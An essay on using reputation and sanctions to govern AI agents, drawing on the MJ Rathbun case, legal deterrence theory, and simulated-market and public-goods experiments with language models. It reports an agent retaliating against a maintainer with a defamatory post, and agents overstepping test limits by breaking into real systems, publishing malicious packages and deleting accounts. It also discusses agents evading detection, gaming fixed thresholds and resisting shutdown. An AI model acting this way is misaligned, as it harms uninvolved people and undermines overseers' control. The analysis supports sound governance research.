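# Reputation and punishment as tools for governing AI agents that misbehave

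## What would it mean to punish an AI agent or give it a reputation?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking many actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. Most current agents run on a large language model, and many work unsupervised for hours or days. Some have caused harm that nobody told them to cause. When people or companies cause harm, others punish them or stop dealing with them, and lawyers, economists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether either response could work on the agents themselves. A small case from February 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties.

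That month an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing plots, downloaded about 130 million times a month. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, described the proposal as a minor performance improvement and clearly the work of an AI. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. The project requires a human who understands the code to take part in any new contribution, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, then searched the web for material on Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology and continued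 submitting code to other projects.

It remains somewhat uncertain how much of this a human directed. Shambaugh charted the account's activity and found that it was active for 59 hours without a break, with the attack appearing eight hours in. This suggests the software was running unattended, though a human could have told it earlier to retaliate. The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* gives that person's account. The operator called the project a "social experiment", sent the agent only short messages, and denied having ordered the post or read it before it went up. After hearing about the bad reaction, the operator told the agent to act more professional, but left it running for six days after the attack. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About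 AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that Shambaugh put the chance of a human posing as the AI at 5%, and that the operator eventually deleted the agent's virtual machine and server.

### The parts of an agent and the people behind it

The name MJ Rathbun referred to several separate things. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) lists six parts of a language-model agent, each of which an operator can replace without changing the others. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that turn input text into output text, and nothing that happens to the agent while it works changes them. Orchestration code calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions that its output requests. For MJ Rathbun, that code was OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own machines, along with scheduled jobs that checked GitHub for mentions and looked for projects to work on. The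 prompt holds standing instructions, an external store holds memory, and an interface gives access to tools. The context is the text the model is processing at a given moment.

OpenClaw keeps much of this in plain text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that one of them, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's personality and values, and that the agent reads it at the start of every session. In MJ Rathbun's copy, the model read that it was a "scientific programming God", that it should not stand down, that each session began afresh, and that the files were its only memory. As Shambaugh pointed out, the agent could edit the file, so its instructions may have changed without any human touching them. An agent's configuration is its model, instructions, memory and tools. An instance is one running copy of a model, and thousands can run at once. Strangers saw only an account name. Deciding whether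 a record or a penalty should follow the account name, the instance, the whole configuration or one part of the configuration is a separate, hard problem.

An AI agent's developer builds the model, its deployer puts the agent into service, and its user gives it a task. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. MJ Rathbun's operator was deployer, user and principal at once, but rotated among models from several developers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. In other cases one organisation fills every role. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recounts a July 2026 test in which an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had built the models, set up the test and assigned the task, so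 it was clear who was responsible.

In the days after MJ Rathbun's post, by contrast, hardly anyone could impose a penalty on the agent. GitHub could have closed its account, and other projects could have refused its code. The model developers could have cut off access to their models if any of them had known what the agent was doing. OpenClaw's creators had no way to shut the agent down, because their program was running on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Only the operator had access to the agent's files. Shambaugh said that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice nobody could find out whose computer this one was running on.

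### Sanctions and what they act on

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) defines legal punishment as something intended to both burden and condemn a supposed offender, imposed for a supposed crime by a body that claims the authority to do so. A sanction is more broadly any burden that someone imposes on an agent or a person because of what it did. A parking ticket, for example, is a sanction that carries hardly any condemnation. The table below runs roughly from mild to severe.

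| Sanction | What it acts on | Who can impose it | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The agent's context, or its instructions and memory if someone saves the warning there | Anyone who can send the agent text | Weights, tools, account |
| Lower rating | The record under the agent's name, and so other parties' choices | Customers, other agents, a platform | The whole configuration |
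| Fine or lost stake | Money, whether the deployer's or funds the agent controls | A court, a platform, whoever holds the deposit | The ability to act, unless acting costs money |
| Suspension | Access to an account, a tool or a model, for a time | A platform or model provider | Instructions and memory |
| Deregistration | The agent's place in a register that others consult | Whoever keeps the register | Copies under other names |
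| Deletion | The running instance and its stored files | The deployer or the hosting company | The model's weights, and any copies |
| Retraining | The weights | The developer | Instructions, memory, account |

A warning to an AI agent is only text, so its effect depends on where that text ends up. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished. The agent may well respond with contrite sentences, but it loses the warning when the context resets. A warning saved in the agent's memory files can last longer. One saved line might lead to weeks of good conduct, or the agent might overwrite it the next day. Warnings can also reach agents that have not yet misbehaved. Shambaugh wrote his reply to MJ Rathbun mostly for future agents that would read the page.

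A financial penalty falls on whoever owns the money. A stake, for example, is a deposit that its owner forfeits if misconduct is discovered, so if the deployer put it up, the deployer bears the loss. The blogger flecart argues that a fine can influence the agent itself only if the agent handles money and its success depends partly on how much it has. Few agents meet that condition today.

Suspension and deregistration both work by cutting off an agent's access. How well they work depends on how many other routes to access exist and whether the operator can return with a new agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats whether operators under sanction should be able to create "new" agents at all as an open governance question.

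When MJ Rathbun was deleted, its operator lost only a rented server, even though deletion sounds like the most severe item in the table because its nearest human equivalent is execution. Hu and colleagues observe that an operator can start the same configuration again within seconds of deleting an instance. MJ Rathbun's operator described the agent's internal structure as unrecoverable, so its accumulated memory is probably gone. But the operator had published SOUL.md, and the deletion did not affect the underlying models, so anyone could build a very similar agent in an afternoon.

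Retraining affects the most agents, because it changes every agent that runs on the new weights, including those whose deployers did nothing wrong. Deployers also have no control over retraining when someone else owns the model. If one developer had retrained its model after the attack, MJ Rathbun could have kept running on another company's model.

### Four effects that a sanction can have

People who call for an AI agent to be punished may want any of four results. Deterrence prevents an act by making the actor expect a sanction for it. Incapacitation removes the actor's ability to commit further acts. Correction changes the actor so that it no longer tends to commit them. Blame declares that the act was wrong. A prison sentence may do all four at once, so people seldom distinguish them in ordinary speech, but a measure taken against an AI agent can achieve some without the others.

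Deleting MJ Rathbun incapacitated the agent but did not deter it, because it had no later decisions to make. The published SOUL.md also mentions no penalty that could have influenced the model before the post went up. The deletion might make another operator more careful, but that would be deterring a human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers deny that incapacitation is a genuinely punitive aim even for people. On that view, switching off a harmful agent is more like recalling a faulty car than sentencing someone.

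Correction is easily confused with punishment because engineers also use the word "penalty." In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the developer scores a model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make low-scoring outputs less likely. The penalty is the low score, which works directly on the weights whether or not the model expected it, remembers it or minds it. According to DeBardeleben, a human sanction matters because it can change the future of the person who acted, whereas a model update changes the artifact. Both are feedback, and retraining may well prevent more harm than a threat would, but a retrained model's better behavior is not evidence that threats work on it.

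DeBardeleben thinks current AI systems lack what deterrence requires. They have no career or standing to protect, and being able to predict that a shortcut will do damage doesn't give them anything to lose by taking it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) set a lower bar in *How to Count AIs*. They argue that an agent with a goal, conscious or not, will refrain from a harmful act if the law responds with a sanction that on balance impedes that goal. MJ Rathbun had something like a goal, to get code into open-source projects, and a ban from those projects would have obstructed it. But the prospect of a ban could have stopped the post only if the model had that prospect in its context and gave it more weight than an instruction in one of its files not to back down. The two positions are closer than they look, because DeBardeleben allows that future systems might come to care about continued operation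 or a good name, and Arbel and colleagues accept that punishing the wrong agent deters nobody.

Blame can serve some of its purposes even if it has no effect on the agent. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the crabby-rathbun account visible as a public record. People who come across the account can see what happened and that others objected.

### How reputation differs from punishment

A reputation system is a shared record of past conduct that others use to decide whom to deal with. According to Hu and colleagues, it helps strangers estimate how someone will behave, and it also acts as a sanction because a bad record loses its owner business. In their example, Uber, each passenger can decide alone to avoid a driver with a low rating, without holding a hearing or proving anything. The company removes the driver only when the rating falls below a set threshold, and in doing so it acts as something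 like an authority passing judgment.

Most loss of reputation is therefore not punishment in the philosophers' sense. The passenger who waits for another car is looking after herself and need not intend to burden the driver. This matters for AI agents because, if an agent's record predicts its conduct, people can use the record to avoid a bad agent even when the agent is indifferent to its rating. Their avoidance results in a kind of incapacitation without anyone ordering it.

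*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for a store of knowledge that many agents maintain together. The rules include a reputation score and formal sanctions that grow harsher with repeated violations. In simulated runs of 500 rounds, no agent triggered a formal sanction, partly because the reputation system had already reduced the influence of misbehaving agents before their violations added up. The runs were also short for testing sanctions that escalate this way. The paper calls the case for formal sanctions as a safety net speculative, but suggests they might matter against an agent that builds up a high reputation and then turns on the others.

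Using reputation as a sanction is more demanding, since a bad record must then harm its owner. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) attributes that harm to the difficulty of recovering. An agent with a damaged record can carry on under the same identity or start again under a new one, and either way it may have to win back customers over time. If it can return to useful business quickly and no identifiable principal suffers for what it did, reputation is less of a deterrent.

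Reputation worked as it should, without a court, in one part of the MJ Rathbun affair. An article about the affair on the news site Ars Technica quoted Shambaugh as saying things that an AI tool had made up. The site's statement about the error drew more than 1,300 comments, the site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh cites this as the mechanism that keeps people honest, and it worked because Ars Technica cannot easily abandon its name. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) gives MJ Rathbun a record too, but under a name that its operator has since retired. The agent's post targeted the reputation of Shambaugh, who has only one name to work under, and about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

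## When would the threat of a sanction deter an AI agent?

A threat works through what the actor expects, and economists have a simple account of when those expectations are enough. The American economist Gary Becker set it out in a 1968 paper, *Crime and Punishment*. According to Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, Becker was the first to apply rational choice theory and cost–benefit analysis to criminal law. Becker held that criminals have the same basic motivation as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. They offend when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that an actor will refrain when

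p × S ≥ g

Here p is the chance that a sanction follows, S is what the actor would then lose, and g is how much more it would gain from the act than from its best lawful alternative. The inequality assumes a risk-neutral actor, for whom a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 is as bad as a certain loss of 100.

Suppose an AI agent would gain 100 by breaking a rule and has a one in ten chance of being sanctioned. The sanction must then be at least 1,000 for the expected loss to match the gain. If detection is expensive, a state can catch fewer offenders and punish each more heavily, but only while offenders have more to lose. If the agent can lose no more than 400, a larger penalty adds no deterrence, and the chance of a sanction must rise to one in four.

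Mistaken identity makes the condition even harder to meet. If only half of all sanctions fall on the entity whose goals drove the act, the wrongdoer's risk is p/2. With a maximum loss of 400, p must now reach 0.5, so half of all offences must lead to a sanction on somebody. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain her. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and hand over her money before a court can seize it. In that case, only punishing both would deter them. Copies of a model that share a goal could behave like the twins in this second case.

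### What the agent must be like

The p and S in the inequality are the actor's own estimates, which may differ widely from a regulator's statistics. To be deterred, an agent must therefore have a goal that the sanction would frustrate, because otherwise S is zero for the agent however much its deployer loses. It must also know the rule, foresee that its act could lead to a penalty that may come much later, and believe that the penalty is real. Finally, it must have control over the act, because a threat can't prevent harm that a software fault or a lack of skill would cause whatever the agent expected.

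The economic theory of deterrence doesn't require an agent to be conscious or to understand morality. Nerantzi and Sartor think the theory may therefore suit some machines better than it suits people. Critics of Becker have long objected that human offenders are poorly informed and do not rationally weigh costs against benefits. An AI agent could in principle behave as the theory describes, by predicting the outcomes of each available action, scoring them on a single scale such as money, and choosing the action with the highest expected score. Nerantzi and Sartor call such an agent a *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly calculating person in economics textbooks.

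### The crime that no human intended

Nerantzi and Sartor's main example comes from financial markets. In 2010 Navinder Sarao, working from his parents' house in Britain, used a trading program for "spoofing", placing large orders that he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. They treat this as an ordinary crime committed with a computer. The program carried out Sarao's plan, and investigators traced it to him.

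If Sarao were replaced by a program whose only instruction is to make money and which learns from its own trades, the program might discover that spoofing is profitable. This would be a "hard AI crime" if the agent chose its methods without human input and no human involved had intended the crime or could reasonably have foreseen it. The agent must also have adopted the forbidden conduct on purpose, since placing and cancelling orders is lawful unless the trader meant all along to cancel. For Nerantzi and Sartor, acting on purpose only requires that the agent foresee a harmful intermediate result and select it because it serves the final goal.

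Criminal law has nobody to convict in such a case, because the humans lack a guilty mind and the agent lacks the capacity for moral reasoning that criminal responsibility requires. Lawmakers could relax those requirements, or they could leave the harm to civil and administrative law, where the penalties may be too small to outweigh the profit. Nerantzi and Sartor propose a separate regime that sets aside whether an agent can deserve blame and treats the sanction as a loss that the agent considers before acting. In their example, a trading agent can gain 10 units by manipulating the market or 2 by trading lawfully. If it manipulates the market, it has a 20% chance of being caught, and would then lose 2 units of reputation even without a sanction.

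| Conduct | Result if detected (20%) | Result if undetected (80%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, no sanction | 8 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Manipulation, sanction of 100 | −92 | 10 | −10.4 |
| Lawful trading | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The sanction leads the agent to trade honestly instead of manipulating. With these figures, any sanction above 38 would have that effect. A sanction of 11 would not, even though it exceeds the whole gain from manipulation, because the agent would expect to incur it only one time in five. When detection is unlikely, then, it is not enough for a criminal penalty to exceed the offender's gain, which is the standard Nerantzi and Sartor take from the legal scholar Richard Posner.

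Nerantzi and Sartor also argue against making the penalty enormous, because enforcers will sometimes punish an innocent agent and because the law sometimes excuses a person who breaks a rule in an emergency. A machine with no moral sense can't recognise an emergency, so they suggest a rough substitute, in which the agent breaks the rule only when the benefit outweighs even a stiff sanction. They admit that this is imperfect, but it may be worse than they allow, because the agent in their example counts only its user's interests. It would break a rule to save its user a large sum of money, but wouldn't break one to save a stranger's life.

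### Deterrence or a design constraint?

An agent may refrain from misconduct because a developer built expected sanctions into its decision rule. Whether this is deterrence depends on where the figures for those sanctions come from. If the developer sets a fixed penalty of 100 for market manipulation, the agent will avoid manipulation even in a country whose regulator has never fined anyone, and even after the law is repealed. The fixed penalty is a design constraint. If the agent instead reads the law, estimates how often regulators catch spoofers, and revises that estimate as enforcement changes, then it is deterred by real sanctions.

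Nerantzi and Sartor would require deployers to maintain a compliance mechanism, where the technology exists, but would let them choose the kind. The agent could factor sanctions into its calculations, or it could be a *machina legalis*, which treats legal rules as commands that override its calculations. A hybrid could treat homicide as absolutely forbidden and lesser offences as carrying a heavy penalty. *AI Crime*, an outline of a research project on the same problem at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, would reserve punishment for humans who fail to build in such a mechanism or who delegate carelessly. The threat would then be aimed at people, and the mechanism they install in the agent would be a safety feature.

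One reason for a developer to put a price on spoofing instead of simply forbidding it is that the agent then needs only one mechanism for both profit and compliance. Prices also suit those parts of civil law that tolerate a breach as long as the party in breach pays for it. American contract law, for example, generally lets a company break a contract and pay damages when that is cheaper than performing. An agent ordered never to break a contract would miss such opportunities to save money.

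But an agent that calculates its chance of getting caught has a reason to reduce that chance. Nerantzi and Sartor's model excludes this possibility by assuming that the agent can predict detection but not influence it. Suppose a trading agent could cut its risk of detection from 20% to 5% by disguising its orders. Even with the sanction of 100, it would expect 4.9 from manipulation and 2 from honest trading, so it would manipulate. The sanction would give it a motive for concealment that an agent following a flat prohibition does not have. Deterrence by sanction therefore requires detection that the agent can't easily evade, which becomes harder to guarantee as agents grow more capable.

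### Whether an agent has anything to lose

Nerantzi and Sartor assume that their trading agent wants money. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that this assumption holds for AI agents in general. Employers and courts influence people through bonuses, fines, imprisonment and disgrace, all of which rely on self-interest. Kolt argues that AI agents do not by default explicitly value money or personal freedom, and that they may not care what others think of them. Kolt draws on the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". They argue that a legal penalty deters a robot only if someone has encoded its cost in the robot's algorithm.

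A developer could try to give an agent the self-interest it lacks, but Kolt warns that this might backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a reason to put itself ahead of its principal, the conflict that agency law tries to control. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Kolt adds that many harms have nothing to do with motivation. If a customer-service agent misstates company policy because a situation is unfamiliar, it needs to be more competent, and threatening it won't help.

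Arbel and colleagues, for whom having a goal is enough, see no need for any added self-interest. Agents adjust to obstacles all the time. If old hardware makes a tool slow, an agent will move the work to the cloud. Even bacteria change course as the nutrients and toxins around them change. A legal penalty is one more obstacle, and it can affect even an agent whose developers never trained it to respect the law, so long as the agent learns of the penalty while working. Money then matters as a means. An agent that is organising a poetry reading has no need to enjoy having money, but it can't do much without funds or computing power. (Whether it must own them itself is a further question.)

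This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that sanctions require feelings, but a less complete answer to Kolt, because the sanction still has to obstruct whatever the agent is pursuing at the time. If a coding agent finishes its task and shuts down before a regulator fines the deployer, the fine doesn't obstruct anything the agent was trying to achieve. An agent that runs for months and needs continued access to customers or tools is more exposed to sanctions, but giving agents such long-term interests raises Kolt's worry about conflicts with their principals again.

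The bacteria are also a weaker precedent than they seem, because they respond to a toxin that is already in the water. A legal threat is usually about something that might happen later, so an agent has to believe it and keep giving it weight. Whether language models do this has to be tested by experiment, but a series of accidents provides some evidence about the underlying capacities.

### Agents that called the real internet a simulation

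*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents can show whether the models met some of the conditions for deterrence, but not whether a threat would have worked, because nobody had threatened the models with a sanction.

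Claude Mythos 5 did the most elaborate damage. It decided to plant malicious code in PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and spent much of the run trying to get an account there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package it eventually published. The model used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning throughout the run, it generally described the internet around it as simulated.

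An agent that believes its surroundings aren't real has little reason to expect a real sanction, but its reward for completing the exercise stays the same. If q is the agent's estimate of the probability that its surroundings are real, Becker's condition for deterrence becomes q × p × S ≥ g, where p is the chance of a sanction if they are real, S is the loss from the sanction, and g is the gain from misbehaving. In one replay, investigators stopped Mythos 5 early in the run and asked how likely it was that its target was a real outside system. It answered 5%, then lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less when they asked why it was proceeding at all. With a gain of 100 and a one in four chance of a sanction, the loss needed to deter an agent rises from 400 if it is certain that everything is real to 8,000 if it puts that probability at 5%.

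In July, Anthropic explained the attacks in roughly this way, saying that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed them to be part of the simulation. By September it had decided that this explanation relied too heavily on the models' statements about themselves. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the history, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the system as real for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes that reasoning as biased toward continuing the task.

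Another experiment suggests that the model's estimate of q had little influence on what it did. The investigators replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them. If the model had been weighing harm to real systems by its likelihood, it should have done so less often. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and it still looked for a simulated route in 22% of those replays.

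Disbelief that its surroundings were real explains even less of Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour. It found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account. When investigators questioned it in replays, it called the company real 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Adding a registration record that showed a years-old business barely changed its behaviour. Without a banner saying that access was not permitted, it touched the company's systems in about 69% of replays. With the banner, it did so in 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. A more forceful prohibition in the user's message reduced the figure to zero. Opus 4.7 did not know the rule, or at least was not paying attention to it. When the investigators asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that its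 actions were not permitted.

Having an acceptable way to stop mattered too. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times before the session ended. An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule, and went on to attack neighbouring systems. The investigators then replayed the session from that point with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It quit within four turns in every replay. In Becker's terms, an exit without penalty lowers g, the gain from breaking the rule, because it improves the alternative. But the instruction also told the model that quitting was legitimate, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of the incentive from the effect of the permission.

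The changes that stopped these models were statements of fact, prohibitions and a way out, not threats of a loss. This makes the models look more like Nerantzi and Sartor's command-following machine than their calculating one, the *machina economica*. But the models followed commands unreliably. The investigators inserted a reminder that Mythos 5 should touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, 55% when it had taken one turn in between, and 40% when it had taken three. A *machina economica* would not give a rule less weight because it had taken three more steps since reading it. The incident runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and a penalty announced at the start of such a run could lose its effect in the same way.

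Anthropic also rebuilt the exercise on a simulated internet to test its newer models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model had expressed a belief that the situation was fake in some way, this time correctly, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems. Laboratory tests of deterrence have the same problem, because the sanction is usually artificial too. A model that detects this may ignore a threat it would take seriously elsewhere, or comply because it has inferred what the experimenters want.

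## Do language-model agents behave better when sanctions are in force?

Language-model agents behaved better under sanctions in one simulated market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of two competing firms. The firms colluded about as much under a written ban as under no rule, and far less when a program fined them for it. The reason is uncertain because the program also gave them advice before every decision. Experiments in which agents must punish one another have produced much weaker results.

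### Fines in a simulated market

The two firms sell the same two products. In each round, both choose how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises, which economists call Cournot competition. Each firm can make a different one of the products more cheaply than its rival, so both can earn more if each sticks to its own speciality. The models could not exchange messages, so they could coordinate only through the quantities they chose.

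The experiment follows a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and each product's price was 100 minus half its total output. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 per round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of only its cheaper product and earns 1,800, while customers pay 70 per unit instead of about 63. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about 356 more per round, but the arrangement is fragile because either firm could earn an extra 200 in the short run by also selling in the other's market.

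Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in both matching and mixed pairs, and ran 90 games under each of three regimes. The prompt instructed each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit. Each model saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes between rounds. The first regime had no rule against collusion. The second added a written ban on coordinating output or dividing the market, with a warning that regulators might be watching, but firms that ignored it faced no penalty. Under the third, a simple program with no language model checked each round's output for signs of collusion and imposed escalating sanctions on offenders.

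| Step | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice, at no cost | Expires after a set time |
| Fine | 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Sustained good conduct, or credits for clean rounds that lower the rate |
| Suspension | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

These fines are large compared with the gain from colluding. In the example above, a 35% fine would cost a firm 630, so dividing the market would stop being profitable once the program fined more than about 57% of colluding rounds. At the 100% rate, fining one colluding round in five would be enough. This is Becker's condition, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state in nearly the same form.

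They scored each game from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how much more the firms specialised, and how much more a single firm dominated each product, than under competitive play. Complete division of the market counts as severe. In the example, it would raise the sum of squared market shares, a standard measure of concentration, from 0.54 to 1, which is 86% above the competitive level. The threshold for a severe score is 80%.

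| Regime | Mean score | Games scored strong or severe | Games scored severe | Mean total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Sanctions | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% | 66,815 |

All six combinations of models colluded less under sanctions than under either alternative. The written ban had no consistent effect. With the ban, collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 in pairs of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 in pairs of GPT-5 Mini.

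The threat of sanctions alone usually did not stop the firms from breaking the rules. In 81 of the 90 games under sanctions, the program imposed at least one, with the first taking effect around the fifth round. In total it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Criminologists distinguish general deterrence, which works on people who have only heard of a penalty, from specific deterrence, which works on people who have already suffered it. These figures look more like specific deterrence, and even that was sometimes slow to work. By round 25 of one game, a firm run by GPT-5 Mini had paid over $3,000 in fines and faced the 100% rate, but had not completed one clean round towards relief.

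It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Before each decision, firms under sanctions received a notice showing their current status, any penalties they had paid, and the other firm's standing. The notice also advised them to "diversify across commodities". Diversifying automatically lowers a firm's collusion score, so a model that ignored the fines and followed this advice would have produced the same result. The written ban also appeared in every prompt and named specialisation as an offence, but it then told firms to choose whatever quantities maximised their own profit, which a model could read as permission to stick to its cheaper product.

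Separating the two effects would take at least two more conditions: one with the same notices but no deductions, and one with deductions but no advice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the prominence of the fines while choosing their settings, but their main comparison includes neither condition. The experiment is good evidence that the combination of notices, advice and deductions works, but weaker evidence that the models were responding to the deductions.

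Another difficulty is that the program looked for the same patterns that the researchers later used to score the games. A firm could regain good standing with a concentration figure as high as 0.65, although in the example anything above about 0.62 would still count as moderate collusion. A model might therefore learn to stay just inside the limit, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds could encourage this. Profits were 16% lower than in the regime without rules, which suggests that the firms did compete harder, but the fines account for part of the drop.

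### When agents have to punish one another

The firms in the Cournot market faced something like a regulator, but in many settings there isn't one, and the participants have to discipline each other. Economists study this with public goods games. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. In a common version, four players get 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. The group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor gets back only 0.4. A player is therefore 12 tokens better off keeping all 20 than contributing them, whatever the others do.

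Some versions let players pay one token to take three away from someone else. A player who expects the others to spend four tokens punishing her for free-riding has nothing to gain from it. But punishers give up their own tokens for the group's benefit, so each player would prefer that someone else did the punishing.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a version with seven copies of the same model over 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose to join either a group whose members could punish and reward each other or a group whose members could do neither. The prompts explained the rules but set no goal. The table gives results for some of the models, alongside results from a 2006 experiment with people. The last column shows the number of punishments per 100 rewards.

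| Players | Mean contribution (out of 20) | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Share contributing 5 or less | Punishments per 100 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Close to 0 by the end | 166 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 8 |
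| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 60 |

Llama-3.3-70B was as generous as the human players, but it hardly ever punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this preference for rewards as a reason to doubt that the models understand deterrence. But the models may have preferred rewards because they didn't reduce the group's total. A reward cost one token to give and was worth one token to the recipient, whereas each punishment destroyed four tokens. A group in which everyone already contributes also has little reason to punish anyone. The rewards might not last if a determined free-rider joined, but a group of seven copies of a cooperative model was unlikely to include one.

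OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, instead usually joined the group without sanctions and contributed little. In one explanation, it wrote that the group had no mechanism to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. This reasoning suggests that a credible penalty might have changed its answer, as we would expect of an agent that can be deterred, but o1-mini had also chosen the group where it couldn't be penalised. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, always joined the group with sanctions when set to medium effort, and contributed around 11 tokens with little variation. The o1-preview figures come from a single run because the model was expensive to use, while the other figures in the table are averages of five runs.

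None of this shows whether sanctions made the agents more generous. The agents chose their own groups, and a model disposed to cooperate may prefer a group with sanctions and also contribute more. A cleaner test assigns the punishment stage to some groups and withholds it from others. Teo (2026) ran such a test in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June. Teo had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, play the four-player game for ten rounds. In the comparison experiments with humans, the punishment stage raised last-round contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. In the Qwen groups, it lowered them at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

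Part of the gap comes from different starting points. Without punishment, people contribute very little by the tenth round, so they have plenty of room to improve. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was still contributing 15.6 tokens in the last round without punishment, so it could not have added another twelve. The largest model was contributing only 8.0 tokens, so it had room for that increase, but its contributions fell by half a token with punishment.

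Some of the models also punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. At two of those sizes this happened even in the first round, when it could not have been retaliation for earlier rounds. The 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish low contributors. Teo treats these results as provisional because they changed with the size of the model and the word used for the penalty. The software that read the models' answers also recorded a zero whenever it could not find a number, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded.

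The prompts suggest a simpler reason for the failure. The prompt Teo prints for the contribution decision explains the shared pot but doesn't mention punishment, which appears only in a separate prompt asking how many points to assign. The printed record of earlier rounds lists contributions and earnings but no penalties. If the groups with punishment received the same text, each model decided what to contribute without being told that anyone could punish it. There would then have been hardly any threat of punishment, and we could learn little about deterrence from the result.

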